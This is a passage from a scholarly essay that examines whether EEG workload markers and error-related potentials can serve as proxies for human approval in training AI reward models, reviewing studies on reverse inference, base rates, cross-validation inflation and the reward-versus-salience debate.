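
The four classes are strict, but a signal that several states can change may still be some evidence for one of them. In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, Poldrack (2006) worked out how strong that evidence is. Brain-imaging experiments normally support statements of the form "if process X is going on, area Z is active". Researchers often reason in the other direction and conclude from activity in Z that X was going on. Poldrack calls this reverse inference, and it is logically invalid unless only X activates Z.

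One of his examples is an fMRI study of rats. The striatum was more active while mothers suckled their pups than when they received cocaine, and the researchers concluded that "pup suckling is more rewarding than cocaine". The findings that separate "wanting" from liking also count against that conclusion, because either one may activate a reward region.

Bayes' rule gives the strength of a reverse inference:

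P(state | signal) = P(signal | state) × P(state) / P(signal)

P(signal) covers every occasion when the signal appears, including those when the state is absent. Poldrack tried the rule on Broca's area, a region on the left side of the brain long associated with language, using a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons. The area was active in 166 of the 869 comparisons that involved language (19%) and in 199 of the 2,353 that did not (8%). Activity there is about 2.3 times as likely with language as without it, so an observer who began with even odds that language was involved should become 69% confident. By a common convention, a ratio below 3 is weak evidence and one above 10 is strong, which makes activity in Broca's area weak evidence of language.

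A smaller region did better, with the ratio rising to 4.5 when Poldrack shrank the cube of brain from 20 millimetres across to 4. Networks of regions may be even more selective, and a decoder that combines many channels works on a similar principle. But EEG locates activity poorly, so it can't benefit much from the selectivity of small regions. Poldrack adds that reverse inference from behaviour, which would include a click on a thumbs-up button, has the same limits.

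### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a decoder monitors a person for signs of disapproval while they watch an AI system work. Its sensitivity is 80%, so it flags 80% of the actions the person disapproves of. Its specificity is also 80%, so it flags 20% of the other actions. The person disapproves of 5% of the system's actions.

Out of 1,000 actions, the person disapproves of 50, and the decoder catches 40 of them. The person has no objection to the other 950, but the decoder raises an alarm for a fifth of those, which is 190. There are 230 alarms in all and 40 are right, or about 17%:

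0.80 × 0.05 / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.95) = 0.04 / 0.23 ≈ 0.17

The figure depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how common disapproval is to begin with:

| Actions the person disapproves of | Alarms that are right | Quiet moments that hide disapproval |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 17% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 31% | 2.7% |
| 20% | 50% | 5.9% |
| 50% | 80% | 20% |

The bottom row resembles a laboratory experiment in which half the trials contain an error, and four out of five of the decoder's alarms there are correct. When only 5% of a system's actions draw disapproval, about one alarm in six from the same decoder is correct, and at 1% only one in 25 is. Overall accuracy doesn't reflect this decline, since it stays at 80% in every row. It can also be high for a useless device, because one that never raised an alarm would be 95% accurate at a base rate of 5%.

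The decoder can still be useful for training, because a reward model can pool thousands of recordings and chance errors tend to cancel. If a share d of people disapprove of some kind of action, the expected alarm rate is 0.8d + 0.2(1 − d), or 0.2 + 0.6d. This rate rises steadily with d, so with enough data the alarm rates would rank actions correctly by how many people disapprove, even though most individual alarms were false.

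Pooling recordings works only if false alarms are equally likely for every kind of action. Suppose the decoder detects 80% of real dislike, but also gives false alarms for half of the people who don't dislike a surprising action and a tenth of those who don't dislike a dull one. A surprising action that 5% of people dislike would produce alarms in about 52% of recordings, while a dull one that 40% dislike would produce them in 38%. The reward model would rate the dull action higher even though eight times as many people dislike it, and more recordings would only increase its confidence in that ranking. A decoder that mistakes one mental state for another is therefore a much bigger problem for a designer than random noise.

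### Why decoder accuracy is not validity

The sensitivity and specificity in these examples are defined relative to a person's real disapproval. Published accuracy figures, like those in the fNIRS study, are usually calculated against labels that record what happened in the experiment, such as whether a block was the hard task or a trial contained an error. Cronbach and Meehl made the same distinction with hunger. A scientist can record the hours since an animal last ate, but hunger as a bodily need also depends on how much energy the animal has used.

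A decoder can score well on such labels by picking up a confound, anything else that differs between the conditions. A hard task may involve more mouse movements, glances around the screen or muttering, and any of these can change the recording. If the experimenter always ran the hard task second, the participants were also more tired and the electrodes drier. Training favours whatever separates the labels best. Testing on new participants doesn't solve the problem, because the hard task involves more mouse movements for them too.

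The label can also fail to match the mental state. Motivational intensity theory, which Richter and Slade discuss, predicts that effort rises with difficulty until success seems impossible or not worth the trouble, and then drops. A person who has given up on the hardest puzzles is making little effort, but the label is still "hard". Treating the label as a measure of effort can also lead to circular reasoning, in which researchers conclude that blood pressure measures effort because it rises with difficulty, and then use blood pressure to test whether difficulty raises effort.

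Very high accuracy can be a sign that a measure is tracking the wrong thing. Cronbach and Meehl warn that an intelligence item that correlated at 0.95 with age among schoolchildren would be suspect, since some young children are brighter than some older ones. The same reasoning applies to a workload decoder. Suppose 100 people each do an easy task and a hard one, and the hard one doesn't strain 15 of them. A perfect measure of strain would disagree with the task labels (easy or hard) on those 15 recordings and match 185 out of 200, or 92.5%. A decoder that matched 99% would have to be using something other than strain.

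Labels taken from the person's own ratings are closer to the target but also need checking. Cronbach and Meehl describe a psychiatrist who rated an easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient had straightened a crooked desk blotter. They thought a test based on counting dots might be as good as the psychiatrist's rating. When a decoder's output differs from a rating, researchers have to find out why before deciding which to trust.

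### Questions for every signal

Four questions apply to any bodily signal that someone proposes to use in place of a person's judgement:

1. Does the signal appear when the state is present? Researchers should bring about the state in several different ways and check with the participants that they succeeded. For a sign such as a frown, psychologists often call the share of cases in which it appears its reliability, which is a different use of the word from Campbell and Fiske's. For a decoder the share is its sensitivity.
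2. Does the signal stay away when the state is absent? This is specificity, and it requires tests of states that the researchers may not care about, such as amusement, surprise and physical effort. It matters most when the state is rare. In the example with a 5% base rate, raising sensitivity from 80% to 95% would lift the share of correct alarms from 17% to 20%. Raising specificity by the same amount would lift it to 46%.
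3. Does the signal agree with other measures of the same state, and agree with them better than it does with measures of different states? At least one of the other measures should use a very different method and have played no part in training the decoder.
4. Does the relationship hold across people, days and tasks? A marker that works in one cockpit may be enough for that cockpit. A general-purpose assistant might help the same person with a will in the morning and a birthday speech in the afternoon, and the decoder would need to work for both.

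## Mental workload read from EEG

Mental workload is the share of a person's limited mental resources that a task takes up. Adding 3 and 4 takes up almost none, while multiplying 38 by 47 mentally during a phone call may take up all of them. Much of the interest in measuring workload comes from aviation, where engineers want automation to help before a pilot runs out of capacity. An AI developer could use the same measure as a physiological proxy for approval, on the theory that a good assistant makes work easier.

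Hamann and Carstengerdes (2026) use this definition in *Windows into the mind* but note that researchers dispute it. One difficulty is separating workload from other states. *Machine learning performance in EEG-based mental workload classification across task types* (Pušica, Mijović and colleagues, 2025) describes workload as overlapping with stress, fatigue and motivation. If so, it is unclear whether a workload measure that rises with fatigue is inaccurate.

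Researchers also disagree about whether workload is a single quantity. *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* (Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, 2019) examines the standard view that it is. In this view, a harder task raises one hidden quantity, which then affects people's questionnaire answers, their bodies' responses and their ability to cope with a second task. The best-known questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), asks about mental demand, effort and frustration, among other things. If the standard view is right, the questionnaire, physiological and second-task measures should all agree.

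### Theta up, alpha down

Researchers often vary workload with the n-back task. A person watches letters appear one at a time and presses a key when the current letter matches the one that came n letters earlier, so 3-back is much harder than 1-back. Researchers expect harder versions to raise theta power at the front of the head and lower alpha power over the parietal cortex, towards the back. Hamann and Carstengerdes attribute these changes to a network connecting the two areas. Its prefrontal part handles decisions, working memory and selective attention, and its parietal part sustains attention.

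The meta-analysis *EEG measures of cognitive workload* pooled 45 effects from 24 studies with 723 participants. The effect size, g, is the difference between average power under higher and lower workload, in standard deviations:

| Band | Effect of higher workload (g) | Confidence interval as printed |
|---|---|---|
| Theta | 0.68 | 0.41 to 0.95 |
| Alpha | −0.25 | −0.45 to 0.04 |
| Beta | 0.50 | 0.21 to 0.79 |

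The alpha estimate is −0.25, but its interval is centered on about −0.21. Intervals like this are normally centered on the estimate, as the theta and beta intervals are. The alpha interval also includes zero, although the abstract calls the effect significant. An upper limit of −0.04 would fix both problems, so the printed limit is probably missing a minus sign. Even then, the interval would only just exclude zero, which makes the alpha half of the marker much weaker than the theta half.

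The theta effect is reliable for a group average but modest for a single recording. Suppose theta readings under low and high workload form two bell curves of equal width, with their centres 0.68 standard deviations apart. The best cut-off between them would sort 63% of readings correctly. The equivalent figure for alpha is 55%, and guessing would give 50%. Decoders can improve on this by combining many bands and electrodes. The meta-analysis found that results varied between studies and that publication bias was possible, so the true effects may be smaller.

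### Many measures, no common factor

In *The Psychometrics of Mental Workload*, Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2015) tested whether different measures of workload agree. They had 150 people operate a simulated unmanned ground vehicle in four scenarios. Participants looked for threatening people in a video feed, watched a map for changes, or did both at once. Meanwhile, the researchers recorded EEG, the heart's electrical activity, blood flow in the brain, oxygen in the frontal cortex and eye movements. They also asked participants how high their workload was.

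Many of the measures changed with the demands of the task. The length of eye fixations and an EEG index of task load distinguished doing one task from doing two. Several other measures distinguished the two single tasks from each other but were worse at detecting when a second task was added. Each measure was also reliable, so sensor noise alone does not explain the problem.

The researchers then ran a factor analysis, which looks for hidden quantities that could explain why measures correlate. If workload were one quantity, people who scored high on one measure should have tended to score high on the others. The analysis found no such general factor. *Psychophysiological Metrics For Workload Are Demand-Sensitive But Multifactorial* (Reinerman-Jones, Matthews and colleagues, 2014), a conference report on the study, describes several factors, each confined to a single response system. As with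 the rats on Campbell and Fiske's activity wheel, the measures correlated largely when they shared an apparatus. However, when the researchers looked at how much each measure changed between low and high workload, heart rate variability and frontal oxygenation changed together, which hints at a broader factor and may reflect effort.

These results make it hard to say what a single workload score would mean. Suppose the harder scenario changes one person's heart rhythm a lot and their theta hardly at all, while another person shows the reverse. The researcher's choice of sensor would then determine which of them is judged to have the higher workload. Two companies could both train an assistant to keep workload low but reward different behaviour because they used different sensors.

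Matthews, De Winter and Hancock summarise four simulation studies, in settings that included a nuclear power plant and unmanned aircraft. Making the task harder raised self-reported workload every time, but the pattern of bodily changes differed substantially between studies. Low heart rate variability usually counts as a sign of high workload, yet in some cases the harder task raised it. Self-report also did poorly as a standard for judging these measures, since only four of ten measures of performance on attention-demanding tasks showed the expected link between higher reported workload and worse performance.

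Noisy instruments weaken correlations, so workload measures could disagree even if they all track a single quantity. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock accept that measurement problems contribute to the disagreement but don't think they fully explain it. They also say that evidence of agreement may be better when researchers follow changes within one person instead of comparing people. This matters for AI training because a developer could calibrate a decoder for each wearer and never need to compare wearers.

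Another reply is that workload is multidimensional, so theta might reflect one component and heart rate variability another. A low correlation between them wouldn't then show that either measure is invalid, just as a low correlation between sprinting and weightlifting doesn't show that stopwatches don't work. This is reasonable, but reinforcement learning needs a single number for each output. If theta rises while heart rate variability suggests less strain, someone has to decide how much each should count, and they can't do that from physiology alone.

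A developer might not care what the components are as long as the score predicts something useful. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock call this the operational approach. Applying it to a reward model would require evidence that the measure predicts approval, but the evidence from these studies concerns task difficulty, performance and reported workload.

### Other states with the same marker

Even if the theta and alpha changes reflected one component of workload, other states also produce them. Hamann and Carstengerdes collected examples from earlier research (a dash means that they list no change):

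| State | Theta | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Higher workload | Rises | Falls |
| Mental fatigue | Rises | Rises |
| Sleep deprivation | Rises | Falls |
| Mind wandering | – | Rises |
| Frequent task switching | – | Changes |
| Negative emotion | Changes | – |

Sleep deprivation changes each band in the same direction as high workload does. A decoder that relied on the textbook marker could therefore misclassify a sleep-deprived user as one struggling with the assistant's answer.

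Fatigue raises alpha power while workload lowers it, so the two changes may cancel out when someone works hard for a long time. Hamann and Carstengerdes cite a 2013 experiment in which fatigue made workload decoders less accurate. They warn that an automated cockpit might not help a pilot who is both exhausted and overloaded, because the alpha signal would look normal.

The meta-analysis *The influence of mental fatigue on brain activity*, which covers 21 studies, reports that fatigue also increases theta (g = 1.03) and alpha (g = 0.85). Both estimates are larger than those for workload, although the confidence intervals for theta overlap.

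Hamann and Carstengerdes tried to separate mental workload from fatigue in two experiments with EEG and fNIRS. In the first, 35 people did an n-back task adapted to flying, at four levels of difficulty in random order. The session lasted about 45 minutes, to limit fatigue. Participants reported a different workload at each level, while their fatigue ratings rose by only 0.69 points. The second experiment used the same simulator, equipment and type of task, but kept the difficulty at one moderate level for 90 minutes. Fatigue ratings rose by 1.42 points, and reported workload stayed constant apart from an early practice effect.

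Frontal theta rose with workload in the first experiment, which is the textbook result. But it also rose with fatigue in the second, although the work got no harder. Parietal alpha did not track workload. By combining EEG with fNIRS, the researchers could distinguish all four levels of difficulty, which they could not do with either alone. The evidence on whether fNIRS could separate workload from fatigue was inconclusive. The researchers concluded that frontal activation indicates rising demand but not its cause, "even under laboratory conditions".

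The participants in the fatigue experiment weren't exhausted by the end, when their average rating was 3.03, or "medium/relaxed wakeful" on the scale. People who evaluate an AI system's answers for an afternoon would probably get at least that tired. If a developer showed them the answers in a fixed order, a reward model trained on theta could learn to give lower scores to the answers shown late in the session. Randomizing the order would prevent this bias, but fatigue would still add noise.

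Hamann and Carstengerdes suggest using context to distinguish high workload from fatigue. Frontal activation probably means high workload when it occurs with a faster heartbeat and a system failure message, but it probably means fatigue after several uneventful hours of flight. An aircraft already records much of the necessary context. An AI assistant could record the time of day and session length, but it would usually have no record of how the user had slept or whether they had just had an argument.

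### A new day

A decoder for everyday use also has to work on days when nobody recalibrates it. Roy, Hinss and colleagues (2022) describe a test of this in *Retrospective on the First Passive Brain-Computer Interface Competition on Cross-Session Workload Estimation*. In 2021 they gave competing teams EEG recordings of 15 people who had each visited the laboratory three times, a week apart. At each visit, the participants did a cockpit-like task at three levels of difficulty. The teams could train their decoders on labelled recordings from the first two visits, and had to identify the difficulty level in two-second segments from the third.

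Guessing would be right 33% of the time, and the organisers calculated that a decoder needed to score about 38% to be convincingly better than chance. The winning entry scored 54.26% and the runner-up 48.20%. Three of the ten valid entries scored between 31% and 33%. The decoders had trained on earlier recordings of the same people they were tested on, so the low scores came from the change of day rather than from differences between people.

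The results could improve with data from more than fifteen people, and with methods that adapt a decoder to a new session or use data from other people. None of the teams used such methods. The organisers had also removed most eye and muscle activity, which made the task harder but kept decoders from relying on it.

Another shortcut remained, however. At the easy level, participants kept a moving target centred and watched some gauges and lights. The medium level added fuel management, and the hard level added radio messages. Pušica and colleagues warn that, with this kind of design, a decoder can learn to recognise the extra activity instead of the workload. A decoder that detected listening, for instance, could identify the hard level however easy the participant found it. Some of the winner's 54% may have come from these differences between the tasks.

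### A new task

Pušica and colleagues reviewed 83 studies to see how much decoders depend on the task. They looked for the best results in studies that varied how often the same activities occurred, without adding new ones, and that tested decoders on new sessions or new people. The table below compares some of these results with the competition winner's. The last column corrects accuracy for guessing, using (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance), where 0 is chance performance and 1 is perfect. The correction assumes equal numbers of recordings at each workload level.

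| Task | Levels | Tested on | Accuracy | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering letters | 4 | New people | 98% | 0.98 |
| Simulated cockpit | 4 | New session | 66% | 0.55 |
| Simulated cockpit | 2 | New people | 76% | 0.52 |
| Air traffic control | 4 | New people | 55% | 0.40 |
| Competition winner | 3 | New session | 54% | 0.31 |

The memory result is impressive, but it comes from a tightly controlled experiment with 13 people. They had to remember two, four, six or eight letters. Eight letters on a screen look different from two, so the decoder may have picked up a visual response as well as the effort of remembering. Accuracy was much lower when people had to handle several activities at once, as they do in most jobs. In the four-level cockpit experiment, the decoder identified rest and low workload reasonably well but often confused medium with high.

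Pušica and colleagues found higher accuracy in some multitasking studies that took their labels from workload ratings instead of task settings. One study reached 94.4% accuracy in classifying three levels of workload. But they also explain that such a test can be easy. In that study's dataset, low ratings came mostly from people at rest and high ratings from people doing the task, so the classification depended in large part on distinguishing work from rest.

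Training on one task and testing on another is harder still. In one study, decoders reached 89% accuracy when transferred between a memory task and an arithmetic task, but the arithmetic also required people to remember things, and the tasks' difficulty levels matched closely. In another, decoders scored 86–89% within each of three memory tasks but below chance when transferred between them. A decoder trained on a memory task and tested in a flight simulator gave workload estimates that did not correlate with the difficulty of the flight.

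### Why published accuracy is often too high

Many published figures look much better than these, partly because of how researchers split their data. In cross-validation, they repeatedly train a decoder on part of a dataset and test it on the rest. Workload experiments usually hold difficulty constant for blocks of several minutes, which researchers then cut into pieces a few seconds long. If they assign the pieces to training and testing at random, both sets will include pieces from the same block.

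Neighbouring pieces of a recording resemble each other for reasons unrelated to workload. An electrode may have shifted, or the participant may have been drowsy or squinting because of dry eyes. The decoder can learn what a particular block looks like and recall its label. In one test of this, reported in *k-Fold Cross-Validation Can Significantly Over-Estimate True Classification Accuracy*, White and Power (2023) randomly reassigned the labels of half the blocks in recordings of emotional states. Accuracy under the usual split did not fall, even though many of the labels were now meaningless.

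In *The impact of cross-validation choices on pBCI classification metrics*, Schroeder, Fairclough and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of cross-validation method inflates workload classification metrics. They used three n-back datasets, with 74 people in total, to test how well four decoders distinguished two levels of difficulty. The strictest test trained each decoder on the first blocks and tested it on later ones, as a real device would require. The most lenient test shuffled all the segments of the recordings before splitting them into training and test sets.

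The simplest decoder averaged 59.4% on the strict test and 66.0% on the shuffled one. The most flexible decoder, which selects the combinations of electrodes and frequencies that best separate the training data, averaged 65.9% and 85.2%, a gap of about 19 points. The 30.4 points reported in the paper's abstract is the upper end of the confidence interval for this gap, so quoting it as typical would overstate the inflation.

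A lenient test can also lead researchers to choose the wrong decoder. The most flexible decoder clearly did best when the pieces were shuffled, but a simpler method beat it on the strict test when the two levels were close in difficulty. According to Pušica and colleagues, 37% of the studies in their review used random splits. Readers will find the practice hard to detect, since only a quarter of the studies in another review, cited by Schroeder and colleagues, explained in detail how they divided the data.

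Better headsets won't necessarily make EEG a more accurate measure of workload. In a doctoral thesis, *Measurement Criteria for Neurophysiological Monitoring and Neuroadaptive Interfaces*, Schroeder (2025) recorded 80 people and found that a wearable device with seven EEG channels could match a 64-channel laboratory system. With either kind of device, accuracy was 80–90% for extreme differences in workload but only about 60% for subtle ones, such as 0-back against 1-back. A reward model would often have to learn from subtle differences, because two competent answers to the same question probably differ less in the effort they require than rest differs from a hard memory task.

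### Why low workload isn't approval

Even if a better decoder measured workload perfectly, a developer would still have to decide what a low reading meant. The assistant might have taken over the tedious part of a job, which the user would appreciate. The user might also be bored or no longer paying attention. In aviation, as Hamann and Carstengerdes explain, the usual view is that medium workload is best. Pilots with too little to do can lose track of the flight and be unready when they have to take over.

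Forming a considered judgement also takes effort. Two programmers might each receive 400 lines of code from an AI system. One reads every line, works out what happens when the input is empty, and decides that the code is good. The other scrolls to the bottom and accepts it. The first programmer has the higher workload, and only that programmer's approval is good evidence of the code's quality. Rewarding the system for low workload would therefore favour code that people accept without reading.

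People often welcome effort, too. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock note that workload and performance can rise together when a task is challenging and enjoyable, as a video game may be. Wilmar Schaufeli's *New paper on the measurement of workload* summarises a study of 10,740 employees, of whom 20% reported a high workload but considered it "just right". The employees' opinion of their workload affected their health and well-being more than its level did. The study used reports about jobs rather than EEG recordings of single tasks, but it shows that the amount of work and a person's opinion of it are separate things to measure.

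The right amount of workload depends on what the person wants, so rewarding medium workload instead would also be unreliable. Someone who is learning Portuguese may want an assistant that makes them struggle to find the right verb, and would be annoyed if it supplied every answer. An hour later, the same person may want a Portuguese parking notice translated with no effort at all, and the workload that suited the lesson would be too high.

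Unlike approval, workload isn't about any particular thing the assistant did. A user's workload may rise because the assistant's explanation is confusing, because the subject is difficult, or because a child is crying in the next room. Even a perfect measure of total workload would not show how much of it the assistant caused.

Lower workload is sometimes a good sign. If two assistants help someone fill in the same tax form, both get every figure right and the person only wants to be finished, the assistant that demands less effort is better. But before drawing that conclusion, the developer has to know that the form is correct, that the person was paying attention and that they weren't hoping to learn how the tax system works. Asking the person is the simplest way to find out most of this.

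## Error-related potentials: error, surprise or disapproval

A workload reading can't show which of an assistant's actions caused it. An error-related potential (ErrP) is easier to trace to its cause, because it follows a particular event within about half a second. When a robot arm reaches for the wrong cup, a designer can tie the change in an observer's EEG to that reach. But the observer may have reacted because they thought the reach was a mistake, or only because they didn't expect it.

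### A family of signals

In the early 1990s, researchers had people press buttons at speed and found a distinctive wave after wrong presses. The review *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* describes seven kinds of ErrP that have since appeared in research on brain-machine interfaces. These are the signals that matter most for training AI:

| Signal | What precedes it | Typical timing | Place on the scalp |
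|---|---|---|---|
| Error-related negativity (ERN) | The person's own mistake | 50–200 ms after the response | Front and centre |
| Error positivity (Pe) | The same mistake, after the ERN | 200–500 ms after the response | Centre and back |
| Feedback-related negativity (FRN) | News of how a choice turned out | About 250 ms after the feedback | Middle of the front |
| Interaction ErrP | A machine doing something other than what the person commanded | Peaks at about 200, 250, 320 and 450 ms | Front and centre |
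| Observation ErrP | Someone or something else making a mistake | 252 ms in an early study, but it varies | Front and centre |

The "negativity" in error-related negativity (ERN) refers to the voltage, not the person's feelings. The ERN can occur without feedback, since people often realise they have pressed the wrong button as they press it. The later positivity seems related to awareness of the error, and some error trials lack it.

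An AI system's evaluator would mostly produce observation ErrPs, whose peaks differ between studies. People watching a cursor showed positive peaks at 200 and 330 ms and a negative peak at 260 ms. People watching robots showed only a positive peak at 300 ms and a negative one at 400 ms. After comparing many such studies, the reviewers could not settle on a set of peaks that defines each type of ErrP. They warn that researchers with a new task could mistake almost any averaged wave for an ErrP.

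To isolate an ErrP, researchers usually average the EEG from error trials and from correct trials, then subtract the second average from the first. The result contains every difference between the two kinds of trial, including how surprising they were. The reviewers accept that some peaks may not reflect error processing. They suggest that interface researchers use the method anyway because the meaning of the peaks doesn't matter for their applications. That is reasonable if the interface only has to undo a cursor's last move, but a reward designer needs to know what the peaks mean.

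Most researchers place the source of the ERN, the FRN and a similar wave called the N2 in the anterior cingulate cortex. This region lies on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, where the two halves of the brain face each other. The N2 peaks 200 to 300 ms after a stimulus that conflicts with another or doesn't match what came before.

### Three explanations

In 2002 Clay Holroyd and Michael Coles proposed that the ERN and FRN carry a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward a person gets and the reward they expected:

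δ = r − V

Here r is the reward and V is its expected value. A negative δ means the outcome was worse than expected. On this account, the ERN appears when people revise their expectations after catching their own mistake, and the FRN appears when they revise them after feedback. Dopamine cells deep in the brain supply the error signal.

Another account attributes the activity to the cingulate cortex detecting competition between incompatible responses. In the flanker task, which many of these experiments use, a person responds to the middle letter in a row while the letters around it may call for the opposite response. Alexander and Brown (2011), in *Medial prefrontal cortex as an action-outcome predictor*, challenge this account with two findings. Recordings from single cells in monkeys have shown little sign of conflict detection. And when experimenters required people to make both responses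 at once, so that the responses no longer competed, the same region was about as active as before. The account also has difficulty explaining the activity in spectators, who have no response to make, although they may silently prepare one.

Alexander and Brown suggest instead that the region predicts what will follow an action and responds when a predicted outcome does not occur, whether that outcome was good or bad. Their model calls this negative surprise:

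ω = Σᵢ max(Vᵢ − rᵢ, 0)

Vᵢ is the predicted probability of outcome i, and rᵢ is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not. After being fitted to people's behaviour in one task, the model reproduced the general pattern of many results from EEG, fMRI and single-cell recordings, though not their exact sizes.

### The cases that experiments leave out

The reward and surprise accounts agree about a typical ErrP experiment. Suppose an observer thinks that a robot has a 90% chance of succeeding and a 10% chance of failing. Success counts as 1 and failure as 0. If the robot fails, δ is −0.9 and ω is 0.9, so both accounts predict a large response. The table adds an observer who thinks the robot has a 90% chance of failing:

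| | Observer approves (success) | Observer disapproves (failure) |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected** | δ = +0.1, ω = 0.1; the usual "correct" trials | δ = −0.1, ω = 0.1; seldom tested |
| **Unexpected** | δ = +0.9, ω = 0.9; seldom tested | δ = −0.9, ω = 0.9; the usual "error" trials |

In the usual protocol, a cursor or robot mostly acts correctly and occasionally makes an obvious mistake. Because errors are both rare and bad, a detector that responded only to surprise would score as well as one that responded only to disapproval. To separate the two, an experimenter has to include welcome surprises, such as a robot finding a quicker route, and predictable failures, such as a robot spilling coffee every time it pours.

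Even if Holroyd and Coles are right, the signal doesn't measure disapproval, because a reward prediction error compares an outcome with what the person expected rather than with what they think should have happened. The expected failure produces a δ of only −0.1, although the observer may object to the ninth spilled coffee as much as to the first.

### Mistakes and unexpected pictures

Wessel, Danielmeier and colleagues (2012), in *Surprise and Error*, tested whether the brain responds in the same way to errors and to harmless surprises. They gave 19 people a flanker task with 424 trials. A triangle appeared after almost every button press, right or wrong, but after some correct presses a picture of an everyday object appeared instead. Software matched the number of pictures to each person's number of mistakes, so the two were about equally rare. On average, people made 53 mistakes and saw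 51 pictures.

The researchers separated the EEG into statistically independent components and picked out the one or two per person that accounted for the ERN. These components also contributed about 46% of the size of the N2 that followed the pictures, although people had made no mistake on those trials. People responded about 26 ms more slowly after a mistake, and about 27 ms more slowly after a picture, than after an ordinary correct trial.

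A second experiment scanned 21 people with fMRI. Mistakes and pictures both activated the part of the cingulate cortex that researchers regard as the ERN's source, along with a wide network of other regions. In *Lesions to the prefrontal performance-monitoring network disrupt neural processing and adaptive behaviors*, Wessel, Klein and colleagues report further evidence that the network handles both. Healthy people slowed down after errors and novel events, but patients with damage to the network slowed down after neither.

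The overlap isn't complete. Mistakes activated the cingulate region more than pictures did, perhaps because the surprise came from the person's own movement. The pictures were new as well as unexpected, so that experiment can't show which property mattered. *Frontal cortex tracks surprise separately for different sensory modalities* distinguishes the two with examples: an unknown animal at the zoo is new but not very surprising, while a familiar shirt in the fridge is surprising but not new. A useful answer can be both new and surprising.

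### Relief and disappointment

Pictures of household objects are neither good nor bad, so a stricter test uses a surprise that people welcome, such as when an expected painful shock doesn't come. Holroyd and Coles's account implies that relief should change the FRN in the opposite direction to disappointment.

Talmi, Atkinson and El Deredy (2013), in *The Feedback-Related Negativity Signals Salience Prediction Errors, Not Reward Prediction Errors*, ran one session with money and another with pain. When an expected reward failed to come, the voltage 230 to 270 ms later was more negative than when an unexpected reward arrived. The voltage was also more negative when expected pain failed to come than when unexpected pain arrived. The two responses were equivalent in location and timing. Talmi and colleagues concluded that the feedback-related negativity (FRN) reflects salience, meaning how much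 an event matters and demands attention, rather than whether the event is good.

*The feedback-related negativity reflects "more or less" prediction error*, a 2014 study, found the same pattern without using pain. The feedback-related negativity (FRN) was more negative when people escaped a loss than when they suffered one, and more negative for infrequent outcomes. Gu, Hu and colleagues also favoured salience in *Neural Activities Underlying the Feedback Express Salience Prediction Errors* (2016), after comparing money with electric shocks. If these results hold for people watching an AI system, an FRN-based decoder could classify their relief as disapproval.

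The best evidence on the other side comes from Sambrook and Goslin's *A neural reward prediction error revealed by a meta-analysis of ERPs* (2015). Laboratories had measured the FRN in different ways, some in time windows that did not overlap, so Sambrook and Goslin ignored the published statistics and averaged the waveforms, tracing them from printed graphs when they couldn't get the original data. Their 55 datasets all came from experiments with monetary rewards, and each crossed good and bad outcomes with either the size of the reward or its likelihood. The likelihood experiments sampled all four combinations in the table above, with winning money in place of approval.

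Bad outcomes produced a more negative voltage than good ones, by as much as 2.27 microvolts at 276 ms. This difference was larger when the prediction error was larger:

| Outcome | Bad minus good (microvolts) |
|---|---|
| Small reward at stake | −1.52 |
| Large reward at stake | −2.20 |
| Likely | −1.56 |
| Unlikely | −3.10 |

Part of the signal depends on value, because it distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones, which a response to surprise alone would not do. But Sambrook and Goslin also found strong responses to the size and likelihood of an outcome, regardless of whether it was good. The response to likelihood peaked at 3.51 microvolts, 426 ms after the feedback.

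In the usual protocol, errors are both unlikely and bad. In these measurements, unlikeliness changed the voltage at the front of the head by about 3.5 microvolts and badness by about 2.3. If both effects were equally noisy, a decoder trained on that protocol would rely more on unlikeliness, and might then classify an unexpected success as an error.

### Acting and watching

The dispute over pain may depend on whether participants had an active role. Stewardson and Sambrook point out in *Reward, salience and agency in event related potentials* that participants passively experienced rewards and punishments in four studies favouring salience, including the one by Talmi and colleagues. In two studies that used pain and favoured value, participants acted to obtain or avoid the outcome.

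To test this, Stewardson and Sambrook analysed recordings from 45 people who did four versions of one task. In two versions a symbol showed whether they would win two pence, and in the other two it showed whether they would hear an unpleasant burst of noise. People either chose between two keys, one of which gave the better symbol 60% of the time, or just watched the symbols appear.

When people chose, bad news made the voltage more negative whether it meant no money or a burst of noise, which supports Holroyd and Coles. When people only watched, the responses to money and noise differed in the direction that salience predicts, but the reversal for noise was not statistically significant on its own. Stewardson and Sambrook conclude that the brain computes both value and salience, with value dominating when people act and a weaker, earlier salience response present throughout.

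Sambrook and Goslin's meta-analysis also found this pattern. They measured how much the gap between brain responses to bad and good outcomes widened as the prediction error grew. It widened by 2.47 microvolts when people were applying a rule they knew, by 0.88 when they were guessing, and by only 0.07 when they were passive. The passive figure comes from five datasets, and two researchers produced ten of the twelve studies with a known rule. People who only watched may also have been less involved in the task.

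This complicates AI training, because a person who evaluates an agent by watching it is a spectator. Spectators do produce ErrPs, but the evidence suggests that these may reflect salience more and value less than the FRN of someone making choices. This evidence is indirect, since Sambrook and Goslin excluded experiments in which people watched someone else perform. A spectator may also care a great deal about the result, for example when a robot is carrying their laptop.

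Hoy et al. question whether any single component of the signal ranks outcomes from bad to good. In a task where people judged time intervals, they found a frontal response to losses and a separate response to wins at the back of the head. Each grew with the size of the prediction error, and their overlap looked like one response that tracked value. A decoder with enough electrodes might still tell wins from losses by the location of the response, so the finding is a smaller problem for practical decoding than for theory.

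Researchers are still working on the question. *Neurophysiological encoding of aversive prediction errors* (2025) uses magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces, to study people as they learn to avoid pain. The participants act, and pain is an outcome they dislike in itself.

Few of these experiments test anything close to a judgement about someone's conduct. Sun and Yu (2014), in *The feedback related negativity encodes both social rejection and explicit social expectancy violation*, asked people to predict whether strangers would accept their friend requests. The FRN responded both to rejection and to wrong predictions. Other researchers have compared the FRN with people's ratings of how outcomes made them feel, and Sambrook and Goslin report that the relationship tends to be poor. There is little reason to assume that the FRN is a good measure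 of considered judgement if it corresponds poorly even to momentary feelings.

### What the signal needs in order to appear

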